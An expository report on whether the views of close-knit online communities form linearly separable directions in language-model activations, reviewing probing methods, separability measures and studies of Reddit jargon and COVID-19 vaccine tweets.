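# Do tightly knit online communities leave separable stance representations inside language models?

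## What it means for a community's views to be separable inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web. The collections include newspapers, encyclopedias, and forums where a few thousand people have argued for years in a vocabulary that outsiders can barely follow. Models learn viewpoints from this text along with grammar and facts. A user can ask a model to write like a particular senator or a regular on a particular forum, and often get a recognisable imitation.

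For a community's views to be separable inside a model, something in the model's internal computation has to differ between one viewpoint and another. Researchers can record that computation and look for the difference. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) did this for American liberals and conservatives in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, and to their knowledge they were the first to do it for political perspective. Researchers know much less about small, close-knit communities. These communities' views might be further apart inside a model than left and right are, or closer together, or what looks like a view might be mostly a style of writing.

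### Activations, directions and probes

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, recorded about 6.6 terabytes of activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress.

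Each text's 4,096 numbers can serve as the coordinates of a dot in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where geometry works much as it does on a sheet of paper. Together, the dots form a cloud. If the dots for conservative texts lie mostly towards one side of the cloud and those for liberal texts towards the other, political leaning varies along a line through the cloud, and that line is called a direction.

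A linear probe is a tool for finding such a line. The researcher collects texts with known labels, records the model's activation for each one, and fits a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the numbers in the activation, the w's are weights, and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts the weights until the score predicts the labels as well as it can. The resulting list of weights is a direction in activation space. Calling every text with a positive score "conservative" and every other text "liberal" divides the space in two with a flat boundary. Linear separability is how well such a boundary separates the two classes.

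*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probing to neuroscience, where researchers fit linear classifiers to brain scans to infer what a person is seeing or thinking about. The method works better on language models because their activations can be read exactly, whereas brain scans are blurry. In one of the paper's examples, a probe on layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter model distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

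Another method takes less compute because it involves no fitting. Subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other gives the mean-difference direction, which runs from the centre of the first class's activations to the centre of the second's.

Kim and colleagues fitted political probes to three models. They prompted each model for a statement by a named US politician, once for each of 552 lawmakers, and recorded the output of every attention head. (An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens; Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 of them.) For each head, they fitted a linear probe to predict the lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard political science measure computed from voting records that runs from −1 for very liberal to 1 for very conservative. For lawmakers outside the fitting set, predictions from the best single head in Llama-2-7b-chat had a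 rank correlation of 0.854 with the true scores. A non-linear probe did almost no better, at 0.855. Without refitting, an average of the 32 best heads also ranked 400 news outlets by slant, with a correlation of 0.798.

The split between Democrats and Republicans is about as mainstream as a division gets. The open question is whether the views of a tightly knit online community form directions that are easier to separate than that. Three answers compete:

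1. People who talk mostly to one another develop their own words and habits, so their texts bunch together inside a model and their views stand out.
2. Models see vastly more text about mainstream divisions than about the quarrels of any forum, so the mainstream divisions stand out more.
3. Probes that seem to detect a community's views mostly detect its vocabulary, or who belongs to it.

Explanations based on distinctive language and on volume of text make opposite predictions, so an experiment could in principle decide between them. The vocabulary explanation is more problematic because, if it is right, a very clean separation could be real and still have little to do with anyone's views.

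### Stance, topic, ideology and membership

The Reddit forum r/climateskeptics has about 43,000 subscribers and exists to question climate science. Zhong, Phadke and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions*, compiled a list of its insider terms. "Trace gas" is on it, a reminder that carbon dioxide makes up very little of the atmosphere. So is "climate alarmism", and so is "gas bad", which mocks what the forum takes to be the other side's whole argument. Now imagine the following post there:

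> You all keep repeating that CO2 is a trace gas. A trace gas can still trap heat. Call that climate alarmism if you like, but we should be cutting emissions.

The invented post is written in the vocabulary of r/climateskeptics but expresses the opposite of the forum's view. Similar posts do exist. Zhong and colleagues wrote messages that contested the forum's beliefs in its own terms, and posted them as replies from openly labelled bot accounts.

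Several different things are true of this post, and a probe could be reading any of them.

We can't tell which side the writer is on from the topic, climate change, because both sides write about it often.

The post's stance is in favour of cutting emissions. A stance is a position for or against a stated target, and Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, distinguish it from sentiment on this basis. Someone who writes that they are sad Hillary Clinton lost is expressing a negative feeling but a favourable stance towards Clinton. They also distinguish a message's stance from that of the person who wrote it, because what people say in public can differ from what they privately think. Our poster might be playing devil's advocate, but the post would still be in favour of cutting emissions.

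Ideology is broader than either. Joseph, Williams and Lazer (2026), in *A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right*, define an ideology as a socially shared network of values, attitudes, beliefs and the reasons people give for those beliefs. They deliberately leave expressed stances out of the network. A stance is something a person does in conversation, and ideology is one of several things that shape it. The post above is a single sentence about emissions, and it could come from a socialist or from a free-market enthusiast who wants a carbon tax and many nuclear reactors.

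Group membership is also distinct from stance. Someone writing in r/climateskeptics may be a subscriber of ten years, a first-time visitor or a bot. Joseph and colleagues also separate social identity from ideology, since a person can belong to a group without holding its opinions. Jargon is much closer to membership than to stance. *IYKYK* (2025), which studies the private vocabularies of extremist forums, defines in-group language as specialised language that a group develops to signal closeness to insiders and distance from outsiders. If jargon serves that purpose, a probe that detects jargon is detecting a marker of membership.

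In ordinary data, stance, membership and vocabulary are correlated. Most posts that use the phrase "climate alarmism" on r/climateskeptics come from members and oppose climate policy. A probe fitted to separate that forum's posts from posts elsewhere can therefore score very well by tracking stance, membership or a dozen words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier can recover the token a model is processing, with high accuracy, from the earliest layers, so information about vocabulary is available to the probe. The invented post helps distinguish these possibilities because it combines the sceptics' vocabulary with the opposite stance. A probe that tracks stance should place it near a Greenpeace press release, while one that tracks vocabulary should place it among the sceptics' posts.

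Neither of the two political studies above labelled the stance of individual texts. Kim and colleagues used a score for each lawmaker's overall ideology, and Tam labelled every tweet with its author's party, which is membership. Senator Rand Paul tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, as Tam points out, and in that dataset the greeting counts as a Republican text although it takes no position on any policy. I don't think this undermines either result, but it limits what we can conclude from them about stance.

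*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) uses "stance" in another sense, for the model's own leaning, meaning how consistently its answers support or oppose a policy. This is a property of the model's output, so a model could perfectly separate the views of r/climateskeptics internally without ever expressing them.

### Measuring separability

This report relies mainly on two numbers. The first is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random text from the first class than to a random text from the second. An AUC of 1 means the probe orders every such pair correctly, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the classes in reverse.

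The second is d' (say "d-prime"), the discriminability index. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, defines it for texts whose activations have already been projected onto a single line:

d' = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √((variance₁ + variance₂) / 2)

In words, it is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a class.

If the scores in both classes follow normal curves with the same spread, one number gives the other. Take a random score from each class and subtract. Measured in units of the spread, the difference has an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

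AUC = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. *HalluTracer* (2026) derives the same relation for linear probes, and is explicit that it rests on an assumption of normality.

Suppose there are two pairs of groups. The averages within each pair lie 2 units apart, and the pairs differ only in how widely the individual texts scatter.

| | Distance between averages | Spread within each group | d' | AUC |
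|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Loose pair | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.76 |

The tight pair looks far more separable, and yet its two views are exactly as far apart as those of the loose pair. This matters a great deal for close-knit communities. Suppose the tight pair is two factions on a forum where everybody writes in the same manner, and the loose pair is two national parties with millions of supporters who write in every manner there is. A probe will do better on the forum. It would be a mistake to conclude that the forum's disagreement runs deeper, or that the model gives it more room. Less scatter is enough to produce the whole effect. (How to measure whether a community is close-knit, and how distinctive its vocabulary is, is a separate problem.)

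Scatter isn't the only thing that drags a score down. Many texts by partisans carry no partisan signal whatever, the Festivus tweets among them. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives a formula that covers this case. Let a share α of each class carry the signal, and let the rest sit midway between the two averages. Then

AUC = α²Φ(d'/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(d'/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

The three terms correspond to pairs in which both texts, only one, or neither carries the signal. With a d' of 2, AUC falls from 0.92 to about 0.74 if half the texts carry no signal. A forum devoted to a single quarrel probably has a smaller share of such texts than the Twitter feeds of members of Congress, which would again raise the forum's AUC relative to that of the feeds, regardless of how far apart the views are.

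Real activations only roughly fit the normal assumption. Tam reports that Republican and Democratic tweets differ by 1.94 standard deviations along the probe's direction at layer 18. The formula converts that to an AUC of about 0.915, while the measured AUC was 0.945. The difference is small, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing a d' from one study with an AUC from another.

The choice of direction matters more. At that same layer, the mean-difference direction reached an AUC of only 0.715. Braun explains how this happens by picturing two long, thin clouds of dots lying side by side at a slant. They overlap heavily when projected onto the line between their centres, but a cut running between them would separate them well. A fitted probe can find that cut because it takes into account the shape of the clouds as well as their centres. Partisanship may occupy several dimensions in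 the model, as Tam infers from the gap, but the gap doesn't show this, since the fitted probe is also a single direction. The gap does show that the separability of two groups depends on the direction along which it is measured, so anyone comparing a forum with a national party has to find both directions by the same method.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue more broadly that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it names the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. Their best example is a small model that other researchers had trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's were 99% accurate. The board and the model were the same, so the lower accuracy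 came from probing for the wrong feature. Something similar could easily happen with a forum, where "for or against cutting emissions" might separate poorly and "with us or against us" might separate well.

### Why the examples have to be new

If three dots on a sheet of paper are not all in a row, a single straight line can separate the red dots from the blue ones however they are coloured. With four dots, no straight line can do this for at least two of the 16 possible colourings. In three dimensions, a flat plane can separate any colouring of four points that don't all lie in one plane, and each further dimension raises the limit by one point.

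Thomas Cover worked out the general rule in 1965. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it exactly. Take m points in n dimensions, with no accidental alignments among them. The number of two-way labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can produce is

2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When m is no larger than n, this sum comes to 2ᵐ, which is every labelling there is. When m is exactly twice n, it comes to half of them. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) puts the result another way: if you keep adding points with random labels, you can expect to reach about twice as many points as dimensions before separation fails.

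Llama 3.1 8B represents text in 4,096 dimensions. If a researcher collects 2,000 posts from a forum and 2,000 from elsewhere, then fits a probe that sorts all 4,000 perfectly, the result is not evidence that the model represents the forum's views separately. Because there are fewer posts than dimensions, a probe could have sorted them just as perfectly if the researcher had assigned the labels by flipping a coin. This risk is greatest for small communities because they supply few texts.

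The remedy is to fit the probe on some examples and test it on others, as Kim and colleagues did with two halves of their lawmakers. When they shuffled the ideology scores among the lawmakers, the correlation on the test half dropped from 0.85 to around 0.15, so high dimensionality alone does not explain the original result.

The choice of which texts to hold out for testing also matters. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fitted probes to tell human writing from AI writing in German texts, where each human original had AI-written counterparts on the same subject. Laubrock held out whole families of related texts because, if single texts were held out at random, a probe could have scored higher simply from being trained on other texts from the same source. The equivalent for a forum is to hold out entire threads or entire authors. Otherwise a probe can score well by detecting one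 prolific poster's punctuation habits.

Held-out scores suffer when training data is scarce. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe with 2,625 training examples in a space of 5,376 dimensions, well within the range where a probe can fit its training data perfectly whatever the labels. In a related test from the same paper, the score on one control measure rose from 0.394 to 0.621 to 0.752 as the number of training examples grew from about 218 to 421 to 852, so the low early scores came at least partly from having too few examples. The number of texts also limits d'. Under the method Laubrock uses, the highest possible d' is 3.64 with 100 pairs of texts and 4.54 with 748. A fair comparison between a forum and a national party therefore needs the same number of texts from each, even if that means discarding nearly all of the party's texts.

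### What a probe shows and what it doesn't

Suppose a researcher does all of this properly, and a stance probe for r/climateskeptics scores an AUC of 0.95 on new threads by new authors. The activations then contain information that correlates with the stance labels, and a weighted sum can extract it. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, which could be a byproduct of other processing and have no effect on the output.

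Lee and colleagues call these two claims representation formation and representation use, and complain that the literature often conflates them. Formation means that a linear probe can read the feature, while use means that the model's later computation depends on it. A probe alone can only support a claim of formation.

A probe can recover much more from a model's activations than the model's answers show. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only trials where a model had answered wrongly. A probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on 74% of them, 37 times the rate of chance. The gap is smaller for party affiliation. When asked directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model in Tam's study was right 64.4% of the time. Tam notes that accuracy and AUC are different measures, but under a normality assumption, the probe's AUC should correspond to an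 accuracy in the mid-80s, so the difference in measures doesn't account for the gap.

Laubrock found that probes separated human from AI writing in short chat messages with a median d' of 1.35. The models' own answers to the question "human or AI?" mostly scored near zero, and some scored well below it. The final version of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, scored −0.81, meaning it leaned towards "AI" more strongly for the human messages than for the AI ones, a reversal that even a high probe score could not reveal.

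When a linear probe can't find a community's stance, the result is also hard to interpret, because the model may still encode the stance in a curved pattern that no flat boundary can separate. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than comparable linear probes did.

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it while the model runs and check whether the output changes in the way the direction's label implies.

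## The case that close-knit communities leave clearer directions

The argument that a close-knit community's views should stand out inside a language model has three premises:

1. People who talk mostly to one another develop distinctive language.
2. Distinctive language makes a community's texts resemble one another and differ from everybody else's.
3. A model trained on those texts reproduces the separation in its activations.

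If the premises hold, d' should rise, because the community's average moves further from the outside world's and its texts vary less around that average.

Researchers have compared the language of thousands of online forums, but far fewer have checked whether distinctive language separates opinions. Almost none of the work below examines the internals of a large language model.

### Measuring how close-knit a group is

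A reply network maps who answers whom. Each person is a point, and a link joins two people if either has replied to the other. Density is the share of possible links that exist. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat have all exchanged replies with one another, and so have Dan, Eve and Fay. Cat has also argued with Dan. Six people make 15 pairs, and 7 are linked, so the density is 7/15, or about 0.47.

A forum's density depends heavily on its size. Someone who argues with 20 people is connected to 20% of the other members in a forum of 101 but only 0.2% in a forum of 10,001, so large forums nearly always look sparse. Zhu and Jurgens (2021), in *The structure of online social networks modulates the rate of lexical change*, found a rank correlation of −0.87 between size and density in networks from 4,420 Reddit forums.

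Density describes a group that someone has already picked out. Community detection finds the groups from the links alone, often by looking for the division with the highest modularity. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, describes modularity as the number of links inside groups minus the number expected if the same links fell at random. As a share of all links, it is

Q = Σ [L/m − (D/2m)²]

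The sum runs over the groups, where m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number of links inside the group, and D is the number of link ends that belong to the group's members. If Ann, Bob and Cat are in one group and Dan, Eve and Fay are in the other, 6 of the 7 links fall inside groups. Each group has 7 of the 14 link ends, so (7/14)² + (7/14)², or half, of the links would be expected to fall inside groups by chance. Q is therefore 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36. If Cat and Dan swap groups, only 2 links stay inside groups and Q falls to −0.21.

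Nobody can try every division of a large network, so Newman uses a shortcut. The method starts with a table showing the actual number of links minus the expected number for each pair of people. It then extracts the table's leading eigenvector, a list with one number per person that captures the strongest pattern in the table. People with positive numbers go in one group and everyone else in the other. The standard test case is a karate club at an American university that split in two in the 1970s after an internal dispute. The method recovered both factions exactly from the members' friendships alone, and the three people with the most extreme numbers were known ringleaders.

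High modularity doesn't prove that a network contains real communities. *Thermodynamics of Community Structure* gives the example of a lattice, a regular grid of points with no communities. Detection algorithms find high-modularity divisions in the lattice, but shifting all the borders by one step gives a different division with the same score.

Bryden, Funk and Jansen (2013), in *Word usage mirrors community structure in the online social network Twitter*, used community detection to test whether groups that talk among themselves also talk differently. Their data came to 75 million tweets from 189,000 users, according to the news site Netimperative. They linked two users only if each had messaged the other, and the detection algorithm had no access to what the messages said. Users sent 91% of their messages to people in their own community. (The algorithm picks communities so as to keep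 messages inside, so this figure is partly its own doing.)

Bryden and colleagues then found that the communities used sharply different words. Of the 100 words most typical of one group, 31 were animal puns such as "pawsome" and "furever". The groups also differed in word endings and in how often they used particular pairs of letters, which are harder to explain by topic. The method could identify someone's community from a sample of their words with up to 80% accuracy, according to PsyPost's *New research discovers the emergence of Twitter ‘tribes’* (2013). These results don't show whether tighter groups have more distinctive language than looser ones.

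Reddit is better suited to that comparison because its forums, called subreddits, have names and boundaries, and because researchers can measure users' loyalty to them. In *Loyalty in Online Communities*, Hamilton, Zhang and colleagues (2017) count someone as favouring a subreddit in a given month if at least half of their top-level comments across Reddit go there, and as loyal if they favour it two months running. A subreddit's loyalty rate is roughly the share of people who favour it one month and still favour it the next. The median rate across 1,440 subreddits was 60.7%.

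Hamilton and colleagues found that the median subreddit in the most loyal quarter was 39% smaller than the median in the least loyal quarter. The loyal subreddits also had denser networks, even when compared with subreddits that had similar activity per user. Fans of a single sports team were especially loyal, while huge general forums such as r/pics mostly failed to keep loyal users. Density and loyalty tend to go together, but they relate to language differently.

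### Scoring distinctive words

The obvious way to measure how distinctive a word is to a forum is to divide its frequency there by its frequency on the whole site. The logarithm of that ratio is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. PMI has a problem with rare words, since a typo that one person makes once gets the highest score possible. Normalised PMI, or NPMI, reduces the problem by dividing by a number that grows as the word gets rarer:

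NPMI = log[P(word | forum) / P(word)] / −log P(word, forum)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means the word is as common in the forum as elsewhere. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) counts the people who use a word instead of its occurrences, so someone who repeats a word 500 times adds only one to the total.

Suppose we count how many people use each word in each forum of a site, and the counts add up to 1,000,000, of which 10,000 come from a single climate forum.

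| Word | People using it in the forum | People using it on the whole site | PMI | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarmist | 100 | 200 | 3.91 | 0.42 |
| weather | 100 | 8,000 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| a one-off typo | 1 | 1 | 4.61 | 0.33 |

"Alarmist" makes up 1% of the forum's words and 0.02% of the site's, a ratio of 50. The natural logarithm of that ratio, 3.91, is the word's PMI. Dividing it by −log(100/1,000,000), which is 9.21, gives an NPMI of 0.42. NPMI ranks "alarmist" above the typo, reversing the PMI order. The typo still scores too high, so Lucy and Bamman consider only the most common fifth of each forum's vocabulary.

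Counting words misses familiar words used with a special meaning, such as "nap" in r/libertarian, which can stand for the non-aggression principle. Lucy and Bamman therefore used BERT, an early language model from Google. They recorded its activations for 500 uses of a word, grouped the activations into clusters, and treated each cluster as one sense of the word. They then matched every other use to the nearest cluster and calculated NPMI for the most common sense in each forum. This separates "python" the programming language in r/cscareerquestions from "python" the spaceship in r/elitedangerous. It also identifies "nap" as distinctive in r/libertarian, where its word score of 0.19 is well below the 0.30 cutoff for words, but its sense score of 0.35 is about twice the cutoff for senses.

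Some subreddits write glossaries for newcomers, and Lucy and Bamman used 57 of them to check the scores against members' own judgement. The median word score was 0.18 for glossary words and 0.01 for other words. The median sense scores were 0.13 and 0.02. The scores pick up jargon, but they miss a lot of it. Only 22% of glossary words had word scores in the top 2% of all words, and 31% had sense scores in the top 2%. For example, the clustering failed to separate "spawn" in r/childfree, where it means children, from the sense used in video games, where characters and items spawn.

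### Loyal forums have more jargon, but density doesn't explain it

Lucy and Bamman scored 474 of the busiest English-language subreddits, using 80,000 comments from each, posted in May and June 2019. They measured a subreddit's distinctiveness as the share of its common words with a word score or a sense score in the top 2%. The more distinctive half of the subreddits had fewer users, but those users were more active and more loyal, and their reply networks were denser. In at least 90% of subreddits, loyal users were more likely than others to use the subreddit's special words.

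This support for the premise that close-knit groups develop distinctive language weakens when the traits go into a single regression. Loyalty and activity still predict more distinctive language, with coefficients of about 0.018 each, but density now predicts less of it, with a coefficient of −0.009. If two subreddits are equally large, active and loyal, we should expect the one with the denser reply network to have less jargon. Lucy and Bamman conclude that density's earlier positive effect came from the traits that accompany it. The four traits together explain 50.5% of the variation between subreddits, and adding topic raises that only to 52.9%.

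Zhu and Jurgens followed about 80,000 slang terms across Reddit for more than a decade, recording when each subreddit first picked up a term and how long the term survived there. Large subreddits picked up more slang and kept it longer. So did subreddits with dense internal links, although Zhu and Jurgens suspect that density may be a by-product of size. Contact with other subreddits was also associated with more new words and longer survival. This complicates the argument, because a forum whose members spend time all over Reddit is not insular.

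The two studies seem to disagree about size because they measured different things. Zhu and Jurgens count any word that is new to a subreddit, even "lol", while Lucy and Bamman count only words that are unusual elsewhere. Members of a huge general forum can adopt a lot of slang and still write like people on the rest of the internet.

Isolation doesn't seem necessary for jargon. Zhu and Jurgens found that between 2008 and 2018, the average subreddit went from sharing active users with 6 other subreddits to sharing them with 2,323, while the number of slang terms found in only one subreddit rose from 1,992 to 23,397. Reddit grew enormously in those years, which accounts for some of both increases, but there is no sign that contact erased local words. In offline communities, by contrast, sociolinguists often find that contact with outsiders wears down local speech.

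Density may still matter at a smaller scale. *The Social Dynamics of Language Change in Online Networks* (2016) found that people influence each other's word choice more strongly across densely embedded ties than across other ties. This is compatible with the regression, because a dense network might help words spread between people without making the forum's overall vocabulary more unusual.

Members may also bring much of the language with them. Hamilton and colleagues predicted from newcomers' first three comments whether they would become loyal, with an average accuracy of 63.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions used the newcomers' writing style and their choice of posts to answer. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where all the users are AI agents. Over 18 weeks, the vocabularies of 42 forums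 drifted apart, with the average divergence between two forums rising from 0.39 to 0.52, even though the long-standing agents didn't change how they wrote. New agents tended to join forums whose language already resembled their own, and those that fitted in stayed longer.

If people who already talked alike gathered in the same community, their posts would give a language model much the same training text as posts by members who had learned to talk alike from each other. But then the tight network of replies, which the argument treats as the cause, would have very little effect.

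Distinctive language is also a poor guide to how long users stay in a community. Zhang, Hamilton and colleagues (2017), in *Community Identity and User Engagement in a Multi-Community Landscape*, scored the distinctiveness of language in 283 subreddits by the average PMI of the nouns in their comments. Subreddits with higher scores tended to keep more of their users from one month to the next, with a rank correlation of 0.33, but the scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many months the average user stayed. Fast-changing subject matter predicted monthly retention much better, with a correlation of 0.70.

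In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also built a simple statistical model of the word pairs in each subreddit and checked how well it predicted comments by active users and by people who commented there only once. It predicted active users' comments better in 60% of subreddits, and the gap was largest where the nouns were most distinctive. So regulars in a distinctive forum write more alike than visitors do. A probe's score will therefore depend on whose posts the researcher collects, since posts by regulars will cluster more tightly than posts by everyone who has commented.

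Most of this distinctive language has nothing to do with taking sides. In Lucy and Bamman's data, the subreddits that use it most are about video games, television, sports, hobbies and technology. r/mechanicalkeyboards, for example, uses many words like "ortholinear", a type of keyboard. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the cooking forum falls in the most distinctive quarter of subreddits and the libertarian forum in the least distinctive quarter. Their measure counts only how often nouns appear, so it would miss libertarians' special use of "nap". Even so, a forum with a strong political identity can have fairly ordinary word frequencies.

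### Anti-vaccine language is easier to recognise

Durrheim, Morselli and colleagues (2026), in *How language divides*, looked at opinions directly. They started from the social psychologist Serge Moscovici's theory of minority influence. In Moscovici's theory, a majority wins people over by making its view seem like common sense. A minority can't do this, so it has to be consistent and visibly different. Durrheim and colleagues inferred that minority language should be more compact than majority language, further from the language of news reports, and more useful for telling groups apart.

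"Minority" here means opposed to the institutional norm. Durrheim and colleagues treat support for COVID-19 vaccination as the majority position because governments, medical authorities and mainstream media endorsed it, although anti-vaccine users outnumbered pro-vaccine users in their South African sample (5,843 to 3,952).

They collected 574,197 tweets about vaccines from South African users in 2021 and drew a sample of 6,000. Three students independently labelled each tweet in the sample as pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine, news or unclear. For each pair of labels, the table shows how often a tweet that received at least one of the two labels received both.

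| Pair of labels | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine and news | 2.2% |
| Pro-vaccine and anti-vaccine | 5.8% |
| News and unclear | 9.0% |
| Pro-vaccine and news | 12.3% |
| Anti-vaccine and unclear | 19.8% |
| Pro-vaccine and unclear | 26.3% |

The coders confused pro-vaccine tweets with news more than five times as often as they confused anti-vaccine tweets with news. This fits the theory, but the pro-vaccine label also covered a wide range of tweets, including announcements of a first dose, fury at the government over delays, and complaints that drug companies wouldn't license production in poorer countries. A category that broad would be hard to recognise whether or not it was the majority view.

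Durrheim and colleagues next trained Word2Vec, a small neural network that learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each word from the words that appear near it. They put each username in front of that user's tweets, so the network also learned a vector for each user. Users who write alike get vectors that point in similar directions. The average distance between two users' vectors, defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, was 0.63 among anti-vaccine users and 0.71 among pro-vaccine users.

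Durrheim and colleagues put this difference at 0.73 standard deviations, but it would improve a probe only slightly. If all vectors have the same length, the average of this distance is proportional to the square of the spread. The anti-vaccine users' spread is therefore the square root of 0.63/0.71 times that of the pro-vaccine users, or about 6% smaller. If the vectors were 6% less spread out in every direction and nothing else changed, a d' of 2 would rise to 2.1 and AUC from 0.92 to 0.93.

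The larger effect is the distance between the groups. Durrheim and colleagues built reference points for anti-vaccine, pro-vaccine and news language, each from 80 typical words, and measured each user's distance from each point, giving three scales. Early in 2021, the scores of anti-vaccine users and news accounts overlapped by only 4.5% on the anti-vaccine scale, while those of pro-vaccine users and news accounts overlapped by 64.4% on the pro-vaccine scale.

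That comparison exaggerates the asymmetry, because the pro-vaccine scale is simply a bad instrument. On the anti-vaccine scale, pro-vaccine users and news accounts overlap by only 19.7%. For two normal curves with the same spread, the overlap is 2Φ(−d'/2), so we can convert these figures:

| Groups compared | Scale | Overlap | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine users and news | Anti-vaccine | 4.5% | 4.0 |
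| Pro-vaccine users and news | Anti-vaccine | 19.7% | 2.6 |
| Pro-vaccine users and news | Pro-vaccine | 64.4% | 0.9 |

The fair comparison is between 4.0 and 2.6. Anti-vaccine users are still easier to tell from news accounts than pro-vaccine users are, and this was true on the anti-vaccine scale in all four phases of the year. But someone who looked only at the pro-vaccine scale would wrongly conclude that pro-vaccine users barely differ from news accounts.

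These numbers are also somewhat circular. A text classifier, trained on the tweets that all three coders agreed about, had sorted the users into camps by their words, so it is not very surprising that the camps differed in wording.

### The American replication

Durrheim and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and repeated the analysis on about 290,000 American tweets. The tweets came from two 75-day periods, one before and one after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. They also had communities that other researchers had detected from who retweeted whom, which avoids the circularity of sorting users by their words.

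Anti-vaccine language was again slightly more compact, at 0.655 against 0.68, which makes its spread about 2% smaller by the same calculation as before. News accounts were less uniform than in South Africa. Most were near the pro-vaccine users, but some were near the anti-vaccine ones.

The prediction that anti-vaccine language would separate groups better held only after the declaration. In the table, a lower overlap means better separation.

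| Groups | Period | Overlap on the anti-vaccine scale | Overlap on the pro-vaccine scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by opinion | Before | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Sorted by opinion | After | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Sorted by retweets | Before | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Sorted by retweets | After | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Durrheim and colleagues conclude that minority language becomes distinctive only once an issue is politicised. Their results seem to fit a slightly different account. Overlap on the anti-vaccine scale didn't fall after the declaration in either set of groups. The asymmetry appeared because overlap on the pro-vaccine scale rose much more. Comparing absolute levels across the two periods is risky because the second had over five times as many users, but none of these results show that anti-vaccine language became better at separating people.

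The retweet communities offer the study's closest comparison between a fringe community and a national party, though it is a rough one. After the declaration, the anti-vaccination community overlapped with the Democrats by 0.50 on the anti-vaccine scale and the Republicans did by 0.48, so the anti-vaccination community was no easier to tell from the Democrats than the Republicans were. The Republicans were slightly easier to tell from public health accounts, with an overlap of 0.17 compared with 0.21 for the anti-vaccination community. These figures cover one topic and one scale, and a fitted probe might find a better direction for either pair.

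A probe for anti-vaccine views could also do well on the South African tweets by detecting an angry tone. In those tweets, closeness to the anti-vaccine reference point had a correlation of 0.87 with closeness to a set of angry words, compared with 0.44 for the pro-vaccine point.

Durrheim and colleagues measured neither density nor loyalty, so these results shouldn't be read as evidence about insular groups. Minority status, jargon and insularity can each occur without the others. Keyboard enthusiasts, for example, use plenty of jargon but have no unpopular cause, and people who oppose vaccines can spend much of their time arguing with outsiders. A proper test would compare communities that hold the same unpopular view but differ in how much their members talk to outsiders.

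### From distinctive text to separate activations

The remaining premise is that the separation between communities' texts carries over into the activations of a model trained on them. Word2Vec gives this some support, since it shows that a network trained to predict words can turn differences in language into distances between vectors. But the network in the vaccine study was trained only on tweets about vaccines, while a large language model has to represent many other subjects as well.

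The vectors also describe people, whereas a probe on a large model is usually applied to one text at a time. Two groups of people can therefore be easy to tell apart even when their individual posts are not. Averaging 16 independent texts by the same person cuts the random scatter to a quarter. If there is no other scatter, d' becomes four times as large. On Twitter, Bryden and colleagues similarly predicted a user's community better as they sampled more of the user's words.

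The BERT results are more relevant to our question because BERT is a transformer, the same general kind of network as today's large models, and processes words in context. Its activations for "python" fall in different regions depending on whether the comment comes from programmers or from players of a space game. However, Lucy and Bamman also trained BERT further on their whole Reddit dataset, and their analyses came out much the same. If the separation came from training on these communities, the extra training should have sharpened it. More likely, the surrounding words are enough to separate the two uses. If a comment mentions missions and cabins, the model can represent "python" as a spaceship even if it was never trained on the forum.

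A model may therefore separate a community's posts because it is responding to unusual words in the post it is processing, or because it learned something about the community during training. The community has left something in the model only in the second case. Lucy and Bamman's remark is weak evidence for the first explanation, since they were studying Reddit's language and didn't measure how separable the forums' activations were before and after the extra training.

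Separating a community from outsiders is also different from separating two sides of an argument. Suppose everyone on a climate forum says "trace gas", including the few members who want to cut emissions. The phrase moves the average activation of both sides by a similar amount, so the distance between them stays about the same. Shared jargon could still help a stance probe by reducing scatter, but the one direct measurement of compactness suggests a gain of only a few percent.

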